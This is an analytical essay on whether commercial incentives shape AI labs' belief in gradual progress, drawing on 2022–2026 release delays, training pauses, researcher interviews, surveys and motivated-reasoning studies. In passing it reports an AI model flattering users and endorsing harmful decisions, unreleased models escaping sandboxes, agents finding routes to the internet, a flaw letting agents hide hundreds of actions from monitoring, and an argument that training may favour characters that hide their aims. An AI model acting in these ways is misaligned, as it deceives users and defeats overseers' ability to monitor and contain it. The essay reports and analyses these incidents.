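Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began offering Claude to customers in 2023, when other companies' public models had come closer to matching it. *Decoding Intentions* classes the delay as an installment cost and contrasts it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly complained to her that the report criticized OpenAI while praising Anthropic.

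Anthropic chose to wait before releasing Claude, and this turned out to be very expensive, because ChatGPT went on to create a market that Claude might briefly have had to itself. But Anthropic couldn't have known that at the time, and a decision is evidence of a belief only if it looks expensive when it is made.

Anthropic didn't bind itself to caution either. At least one early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, came to believe that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier, but some employees later described this as a loose strategy, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' best models. The 2022 delay is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic's leaders would act with more at stake, though it is decent evidence of what they believed then.

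OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board first learned about the launch on Twitter. Altman responded that he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried the launch after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

The incentive explanation predicts that a lab will hurry a release because of a rival. But ChatGPT was also a small technical step. OpenAI built it on a model closely related to ones it already sold to developers, and described the launch as a research preview, so it could reasonably have expected few new dangers. If Toner is right that the board was not told beforehand, however, that is hard to reconcile with careful iterative deployment, because a company that regarded the launch as a safety experiment on the public would normally tell the people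 responsible for overseeing it.

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling systems smarter than people, resigned. He publicly explained that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The year before, OpenAI had promised this work a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

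Leike took a risk in speaking out, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing employees who criticized the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this term soon afterwards, and Altman said the company had never enforced it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he wasn't neutral about OpenAI for long, but that doesn't make his account of the previous months false.

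Leike's complaint is more damaging than a complaint about haste, because releasing a system makes later ones safer only if somebody has the time and the computers to study what went wrong. If he is right, OpenAI kept releasing systems, which earned it money, while underfunding the study of failures that is supposed to justify iterative deployment.

The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 is a small example of the same problem. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT on April 25, and users quickly noticed that it had become excessively flattering and even endorsed harmful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an unusually frank account of the mistake. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI launched it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and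 said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

The withdrawal is weak evidence of sincerity, since reinstating the previous version was easy and leaving an embarrassing product in place would have been more damaging. The launch is more informative, because OpenAI had a warning from experts and encouraging numbers from users, and it acted on the numbers. The reason may not have been greed, since vague impressions are hard to weigh against measurements, but the error was in the direction the incentive explanation predicts.

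### The pauses and delays of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication from CPPPE, says Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was too good at hacking. Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies so that defenders could get ahead before less careful developers had models with similar abilities.

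Anthropic acted here on its own tests, without waiting for an attack on the public, and gave up general sales of its best model. That is fairly good evidence of sincerity, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be cautious, since a wave of break-ins carried out with Claude would have been disastrous for its business.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic's models had got into outside organizations' systems during tests. At the end of August, the company said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several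 weeks.

About three weeks after OpenAI lifted its hold, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found several ways onto the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on October 1.

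The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

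Under iterative deployment, a lab should respond to an incident by stopping, finding the cause and fixing it before restarting. OpenAI restarted in August believing that it had done enough, but had to stop again within a month. This may show that a company in a race stops looking for problems once it has found enough to explain the last incident, even though it should keep looking. It doesn't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

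On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Customers pay partly for persistence, so the commercial and safety judgments conflicted in this case.

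The timing could suggest a publicity stunt, since OpenAI's president was due at the White House the next day for a meeting about AI safety. But The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI commented, which makes a stunt less likely. The decision also followed weeks of embarrassing disclosures, so OpenAI would have suffered badly if the model had misbehaved while customers were using it. On balance, I think the decision was closer to sincere iterative deployment than any of OpenAI's earlier ones.

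The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Seven weeks might have been enough to fix the problem, or OpenAI might have lowered its standard because of the timing. Running both models through the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, against a threshold that OpenAI had fixed in advance, would show which happened.

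A lab can also hold back a product without holding back the technology. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic employees described unreleased models that are more capable than anything on sale but harder to control, and that some may never reach the public. Neither company had announced a general halt. A lab can still use such a model for AI research, so keeping it private costs less than the lost sales, and may even help the lab pull ahead. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

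For this reason, the steps Anthropic announced on November 30 are more interesting than another delayed release. It put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If a new model made its researchers 20% more productive, Anthropic would lose about three days' worth of research per model by waiting.

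Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it the closest example of unforced restraint since 2022. Readers of a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, argued about whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The transfer of staff makes a fake pause less likely, but the pause may still have done little to slow Anthropic's planned work.

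Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but he also said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently delay one model without thinking that the whole field is moving too fast.

### When restraint pays

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised revenue by 20%, the six-week delay cost roughly $1.6 billion. The delay could cost far more if a rival took the lead, and Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But OpenAI had also lost time to safety problems that autumn, so the gap between the two may not have changed.

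Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, ABC News reports, though other news may have caused the rise, especially as technology shares had recently fallen sharply.

Labs also have good commercial reasons to be cautious. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any lab's AI could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns of lawsuits over harm done by its models. Such warnings are easy to make, since companies routinely list everything that might go wrong. Still, they describe real costs that even a completely selfish company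 would want to avoid.

Amodei makes the commercial value of good conduct part of his strategy. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. If he's right, market rewards for restraint are very good for safety, but the stronger they are, the less we can infer about a lab's sincerity from its restraint.

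The commercial explanation doesn't fit the details well, however. A company that cared only about its reputation would prefer visible signs of caution that didn't slow its research. Moving a hundred specialists away from building the next model does slow research, and it is a poor way to impress people who mostly don't know what those specialists do.

### Whether investors leave any choice

Some critics think a frontier lab has to behave like any other company or stop competing, however sincerely its leaders care about safety. Staying at the frontier takes enormous amounts of compute, which only giant technology companies and large investors can pay for. These funders won't spend billions on a model that the lab might decline to sell for altruistic reasons, so a lab that isn't visibly pursuing profit will lose its funding to one that is.

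The critics' favourite example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board used its legal power to fire Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was out. The board's formal right to put the mission above the money gave it little power in practice. But the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour and hadn't tried to stop a particular model, so the episode doesn't quite show what would happen to a chief executive who wanted to stop one.

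Investors have less direct power over Anthropic than the argument implies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives the founders room to choose caution, though it doesn't constrain them much, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

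The pressure comes mainly from spending commitments. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, which is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even without threats from Wall Street, the company must either grow very quickly or find some way out of these commitments. It could afford a six-week delay, but not a two-year halt.

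Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. He thinks the filing downplays both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model on its own. In this case, it acted more cautiously than its statements to investors suggested.

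The strong version of the argument, that investors leave labs no room for anything but profit-seeking, looks false, because the labs stopped several times when they could have carried on for at least a while. A weaker version could still be true, that investors and spending commitments limit how long a lab can stop. Every pause in 2026 lasted weeks, so none of them showed what a lab would do if its researchers found a problem that might take years to solve.

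There is also a non-commercial reason for stopping only briefly. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those numbers, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points if Anthropic alone dropped out, so even someone with no shares in Anthropic should want it to keep going. The conclusion depends on that gap, and people who work at a lab have strong reasons to overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals.

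### What conduct can't settle

The cases count against the crudest version of the charge, that iterative deployment is just something the labs say. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes stopped when the results were bad, and Anthropic sometimes stopped before anything had gone publicly wrong. The cases are much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning. A researcher who has talked herself into believing in gradual progress would also stop after a bad test, fix the fault and sincerely conclude that it's safe to carry on.

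None of this shows that progress will be gradual, either. Stopping after every warning keeps a lab safe only if warnings come, and the continuity premise is about whether they will. A perfectly honest lab could halt at every sign of trouble, and so have a spotless record of caution, until the next model was suddenly capable enough to cause a catastrophe on its first day.

Restraint can even suggest that a lab doubts progress will be gradual. A lab that was certain its next model would be only slightly more capable than the last, and that existing safeguards would still work on it, would have little reason to delay training. When Anthropic delayed pretraining without any incident to explain the decision, it acted as if it thought its next model might be too capable for its existing safeguards.

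## Whether people with no stake in the labs also expect gradual progress

If working for a lab makes people believe in gradual progress, the belief should be less common among people who don't work for one. This is difficult to check, partly because outsiders don't always use "gradual" the way the labs do. Some mean only that no single team will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

### Outsiders on both sides

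Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against a sudden takeoff in an online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, seven years before OpenAI existed. He held that innovation mostly comes in many small pieces spread across the economy, so one small team's AI was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. He accepted that growth could be very fast, but he expected many people to share in it.

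Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' historical research, found none of the usual arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress convincing. In 2022 she wrote an essay urging people to take slowing AI down more seriously, so she is very unlikely to have adopted the premise of gradual progress to justify building AI.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even more gradual change than the labs do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will take decades to transform society because organizations are slow to adopt new methods. This is mostly a claim about adoption, so someone could agree with it and still think that a new model might suddenly gain a dangerous ability.

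Yudkowsky and Soares have no stake in the labs either, and they reject the assumption of gradual progress. According to a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*, they expect that people will be able to draw some smooth curves of AI progress after the fact, but they don't think those curves will be the ones that matter most, or that anyone can pick them out beforehand. The essay's author replied that he also expects some sudden jumps, mostly in things nobody cares about. So both sides expect some progress to be smooth and some to be sudden, but they disagree about which kind will matter.

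People can clearly come to expect gradual progress without a commercial motive. But we can't tell from a handful of well-known people whether this expectation is more common inside the labs than outside.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs, four who used to work at one and nine academics. They asked how AI would automate AI research, and whether there was already a clear, continuous path to that point.

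The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. The academics were more divided, and several thought progress would require a conceptual breakthrough. Former lab researchers gave mixed answers. This roughly fits the incentive explanation, since the people with the biggest stake were the most confident that no breakthrough was needed.

The academics were more skeptical than the lab researchers of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. So the lab researchers expected smoother progress toward automated research, but were more open to explosive growth after that. This would be odd if they expected gradual progress because they wanted to believe it would be manageable. One lab researcher disagreed with the others, complaining that people imagine self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working one day,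 and said that "to me, it seems much more gradual".

The participants explained the divide in several ways. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched confident arguments against rapid progress fail every couple of years. Others pointed out a selection effect, in which "deep believers" leave academia to join labs. Skeptics said that labs have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors.

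Academics face their own pressures. A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where failing to criticize suggests that you don't know enough. A student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being thought "a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher said that academics worried about losing funding. Comparing lab staff with academics therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having a stake in the labs.

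The study is also small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and 25 accepted. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If the two groups thought alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12% of the time. Field and colleagues present their results as descriptive. They also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the participants' positions for their charts.

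### What the surveys asked

Larger surveys reduce the problem of small numbers, but their questions fit the dispute less well. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of several groups of experts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reached 2,778 AI researchers, using questions nearly identical to those in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answers questions about AI repeatedly over several years, and *Introducing LEAP* reports early results.

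| Survey | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Once machines reach human level, how likely are they to greatly surpass people in most professions within 2 years? Within 30? | 10% and 75% |
| AI Impacts | When will unaided machines outperform people at every possible task? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 50% chance by 2116 |
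| AI Impacts | Could AI that does nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years? | Slightly more than half gave at least about an even chance |
| *Introducing LEAP* | What share of the panel will say that AI in 2030 best matches a "rapid" scenario? | 23% |

None of these questions is about whether capabilities will jump relative to inputs. The one about tenfold acceleration comes closest, but an acceleration caused by millions of automated researchers could be consistent with the continuity premise, because their work is an input.

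The wording of the question also matters a lot. AI Impacts' respondents put machines that can do every task better than people in 2047, but machines that can do every job 69 years later, in 2116, even though the first kind of machine could presumably do every job. Someone could therefore make experts seem to expect fast or slow progress by choosing which date to quote.

The LEAP figure is even easier to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported 23% as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario, then changed the wording after criticism. A panelist who was certain the scenario wouldn't happen could still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of her colleagues to misjudge the state of AI in 2030.

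Unlike the other polls, Müller and Bostrom's predates OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran it in 2012 and 2013, and the typical expert already thought AI was unlikely to go from human level to far beyond it within two years. The 100 most-cited AI researchers were more doubtful, typically giving it a 5% chance. Many experts therefore doubted a sudden takeoff before today's labs had anything to gain from assuming gradual progress.

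### Disagreement inside the labs

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published anonymous reactions to the list. They agreed with much of it, but most rejected the idea that some developer would have to end the danger with a single drastic act. They listed the questions behind their disagreements, including whether capabilities would increase smoothly.

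Less than three years later, Google DeepMind's safety plan relied on the assumption that progress would be gradual. The change could reflect the scaling studies of 2024 or the needs of a team that had to write a plan. Either way, the company's alignment researchers had not previously treated the question as settled.

Anthropic's staff disagree too. In November 2025 one of its researchers published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues. The author thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but that this is weak evidence about later ones, because developers haven't yet met the hard parts of the problem. People can still read today's models' output and see when it's wrong. Once they can't, developers may need to get alignment right on the first attempt.

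The essay gives a reason why safety lessons might not transfer even if capabilities grow smoothly. A language model can play many characters, and training strengthens whichever ones succeed. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so training discourages that character. As the model improves, it starts to succeed in the role, and training may begin to favour a character that is much better at hiding its aims. Developers who had learned to catch the earlier, clumsier characters might miss this one.

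The author has also revised his published probabilities in response to evidence. He used to give a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment that arises in pretraining alone, but cut this to 1–5% because the problem hasn't appeared in larger models. He had put the chance of danger from training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods at 20–25%. This is still his main worry, since labs have done too little of this training to test whether it is dangerous.

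This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic makes its staff repeat a reassuring message. The author thanks Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike for their comments. But we can't infer what the people who approve training runs believe from disagreement among researchers. One outside researcher who knows many of the staff guesses that Anthropic's leaders put the chance of disaster from misalignment at about a fifth of his own estimate, while the more opinionated alignment researchers are closer to his view. If he's right, the people with the most power and the largest shareholdings are also the least worried.

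### People who changed employer

Comparing a person's views before and after they join or leave a lab is a better test than comparing two different people, because upbringing, training and temperament stay the same. If having a stake in a lab affects what people believe, they should become more confident of gradual progress after joining and less confident after leaving.

Paul Christiano argued for gradual progress in 2018 while at OpenAI. He left in early 2021 and still defended much the same view against Yudkowsky later that year, when he ran a nonprofit. A former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano has since been "vindicated" on this point. The researcher had little reason to favour him, and in the same essay accuses people at the labs of extreme motivated reasoning and criticizes Christiano for not speaking out against OpenAI.

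The essay's author also understands that Christiano opposed OpenAI's push to build much larger language models, though he defended some work that made models more useful. If the premise of gradual progress served mainly to justify scaling, Christiano, its best-known advocate, should have been more willing to support scaling. The author argues that the premise even supports restraint, because if AI gradually speeds up its own development, the effects of any early push will compound and bring the dangerous period closer.

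Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI progress in 2021, joined OpenAI in 2022, and left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. A year later he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year by automating its own research. That pace is extremely fast, but the scenario still passes through recognizable stages and extrapolates from existing trends.

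Jan Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and publicly criticized OpenAI when he left. For years he has argued that developers should use AI systems to do alignment research, which works only if a system becomes useful for that research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. He kept this view as he moved between companies, but all three were frontier labs, so his career doesn't show whether people with no stake in the labs would agree.

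It can be hard to say when someone's stake in the labs begins. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 after years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. But he had long been married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had sat on OpenAI's board after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He therefore had ties to the labs before he wrote his 2021 essays, which argued that AI could bring explosive scientific progress, even though he didn't yet work at Anthropic.

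The fullest account of such a move comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He acknowledges that his salary, shares and a possible echo chamber might distort his views, though he notes that he already owned shares in other AI companies. He says he will keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave, and stay in touch with people who disagree. But he doesn't rule out coming to agree with his colleagues, because they might be right.

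Carlsmith published most of his views before he joined Anthropic, so readers can see whether they change. He was much less optimistic than the labs when he joined. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future, and he thinks no one has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem, in a field where people can't learn from the most important failures. That comes close to denying that iterative deployment can work all the way to superintelligence.

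He took the job anyway, because he thinks it might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. So a thoughtful person can decide to work at a lab without first persuading himself that its safety plan is sound.

These few careers give little sign that people change their minds about continuity when they change jobs, which fits the suggestion in *Continuity Assumptions* that such intuitions form early and rarely shift. But someone who hopes to work at a lab may talk himself into its outlook years before he joins, and comparing his views before and after the move would miss this. In *What just happened?*, a man who joined OpenAI says that he did so largely to be close to power, that this warped his reasoning, and that he once voted down a post criticizing the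 company for fear of alienating it.

### Arnold's exchange with Anthropic staff

In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote up his disagreements with Anthropic after years of arguing with its employees. He suspects they have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low. He also thinks the company's leaders are reasonably earnest, and admits he found it harder than he expected to build a decisive case against them.

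To find where the disagreement lies, Arnold proposed asking how likely it is that aligning superintelligence is so hard that it needs a pause of ten years or more. He argued that even someone who gave this only a 15% chance should think it crazy to race as Anthropic does. He put the chance that the problem is really hard at about 60%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, agreed that 15% would be high enough to matter, but put his own figure at around 5%.

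Honest people could easily give answers as far apart as 5% and 15% to a question this vague, and nobody has the data to say which number is better, so the gap can't be taken as the size of the bias.

One commenter, who doesn't work at Anthropic, said the number mattered less than Arnold thought. The commenter's own estimate was about 5%, and he said that raising it even to 50% wouldn't really change his strategy. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from about 40% to 20%, and he thought such a pause was much easier to get than a 20-year one. If one campaign could raise the chance of a one-year pause by ten percentage points, and another could raise the chance of a 20-year pause by one point, the first would lower the overall risk by 2 points. The second would lower it by only 0.35 points, assuming the longer pause would cut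 the risk to 5%. Arnold partly conceded the argument.

If Anthropic's staff would think its strategy sensible whether the chance was 5% or 50%, they have less reason to fool themselves about the chance. That weakens one version of the claim that commercial incentives explain why labs assume gradual progress.

Another employee, Drake Thomas, gave what amounts to an informal version of the continuity premise. He accepted that current methods won't control an AI of unlimited power. But he asked whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way people could check, and whether that one could do the same for a 160. The chain might break at some point, and he asked whether that would happen before AI was capable enough to help end the danger. Arnold thought this a fairly reasonable question and said he hadn't seen the pessimists answer it thoroughly.

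A harsher commenter pointed out that Anthropic's employees, including those who judge whether its models are safe, hold a lot of its shares. Safety tests still leave a great deal to interpretation, and the more room there is for judgment, the more a financial interest can influence the result. This seems right, and it also applies to forecasts of sudden jumps, where the evidence is at least as ambiguous.

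### The critics' interests

In another online argument, a critic said that most people who expect ordinary deep learning research to solve alignment probably believe it out of convenience, because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs at AI companies without feeling guilty. His opponent called this "selective cynicism" and said he had heard the same argument about theorists, who supposedly prefer a pleasant nonprofit job to competing in mainstream machine learning. He found neither version convincing.

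The reply is somewhat persuasive. MIRI depends on donors who think AI is likely to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky has staked his reputation on that view for two decades. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. If either of them decided that progress would be gradual and safety lessons would mostly transfer, he would have to disown much of his life's work. Narayanan and Kapoor would also find it awkward to retract their claim that AI is a normal technology.

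But even if both sides have interests, those interests may not be equally strong. A nonprofit researcher might lose a job and some friends by changing his mind. An early Anthropic employee might own millions of dollars in shares whose value depends on the company's growth. Some critics have also acted against their financial interests. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

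Reputation can bias people as badly as money can, and someone who has publicly predicted disaster for 20 years may be harder to persuade than a young engineer with stock options. It makes sense to discount everyone's confidence somewhat and to give extra weight to people who say things their own side won't like. Grace, who expects gradual progress but favours slowing down, is one example. Another is the Anthropic researcher who tells his colleagues that the good behaviour of today's models proves little.

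### Which way the incentive points

Labs can also profit from predicting sudden leaps, although the commercial explanation assumes that they benefit when people expect gradual progress. Investors value a company that might soon automate science far more than one that will improve its chatbot a little every year. If the first lab to automate AI research could pull permanently ahead, investors also have a reason to back the leader now.

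Lab leaders have often made more dramatic predictions than outside experts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and contrasts it with a study in which the average expert expected much slower progress. This fits the complaint that labs over-promise, and suggests that sounding reassuring was not their main aim.

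Some senior people at the labs have now also co-written a warning about a sharp acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. The 22 authors include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning who work outside the labs. They say such an explosion would be "a qualitative shift" from the largely steady progress of recent years.

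Their argument depends partly on a number called r, which measures the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI means a larger and more capable research workforce, but new discoveries also get harder to make. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because the growing difficulty then outweighs the gains in workforce. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this acceleration.

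People with and without a stake in the labs signed the same forecast, which counts against the idea that the stake determines the view. The incentive explanation also fits opposite predictions equally well, so neither prediction supports it. If a lab predicts steady progress, critics can say it wants to reassure regulators, and if it predicts explosive progress, they can say it wants to excite investors.

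But a more precise version of the charge is that labs assume the kind of progress that would suit them best, which is fast enough to justify enormous investment but smooth enough for them to manage. The continuity premise allows this combination because it sets no limit on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world so fast, while Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could manage it if it did. Belief that progress will be both fast and manageable seems more common inside the labs than outside, although selection alone could produce that difference, since people who believe both have the most reason to apply.

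## How financial interest has shaped belief in other fields

In the AI industry, it is hard to tell whether a financial stake changes people's beliefs or whether people with certain beliefs seek one out. In other fields, some researchers have been able to assign stakes at random, and others have checked what people with a stake said against an answer that later became clear. They found good evidence that financial interest can distort sincere belief, but the size of the effect varies enormously between fields.

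### How people come to believe what they want

The psychologist Ziva Kunda's classic paper *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular answer. The first group usually thinks harder and makes fewer careless mistakes. The second group also reasons, but it searches memory for facts that support the answer it wants. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university might remember more of her successes than her failures, then work out a theory about why her personality suits academic life. She feels objective because she doesn't notice the evidence she has left out.

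Kunda thinks people can't believe something merely because they want to. They need a justification that looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer, and when they can't find one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. So bias should have the most influence where the evidence is mixed, as it is for AI progress. Averages across many skills rise fairly smoothly while individual skills sometimes jump, so someone at a lab who wanted to expect gradual progress could find plenty of true facts to support that view. A carefully argued paper therefore doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since a biased researcher would also want a good argument.

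A financial motive may influence only which question people ask. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. The first group remembered more of their own extraverted behaviour and rated themselves as more extraverted. People tend to look for examples that fit whatever idea they are testing. A safety team trying to show that the next model will resemble the last could therefore find more evidence of resemblance than a team looking for signs of a jump, even if nobody on either team cared about the share price.

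Kunda is more confident that the bias exists than about how it works. She calls the evidence for biased memory search mostly indirect and the case for it "by no means ironclad". Psychologists were still debating the subject 35 years later, when *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) examined three open questions about it.

### The same lawsuit from two sides

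The cleanest evidence that financial interest shapes belief comes from the bargaining experiments reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997). The researchers randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same documents from a real case. Before negotiating, each person privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000. On average, the plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than the defendants.

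Selection can't explain the result, because participants were randomly assigned to sides. They are also unlikely to have misstated their beliefs strategically, since their guesses were private and exaggerating could only cost them their bonus. The bias seems to have come from motivated reasoning, even though participants were only playing a role in a game with a few dollars at stake.

In a second version, some pairs learned their sides only after reading the documents. About 6% of them failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their sides from the start. So knowing their side while reading caused most of the failures to settle, which fits Babcock and Loewenstein's conclusion that people evaluate information selectively. Lab employees already know their side when they read each new result about AI progress, and so do the labs' established critics.

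The bias also appears among professional negotiators. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiated pay, both sides pointed to what nearby districts paid, but each tended to choose districts that helped its own case. Both sides could make such selective comparisons without saying anything false.

### Drug trials

Medicine offers far more data. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review was for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

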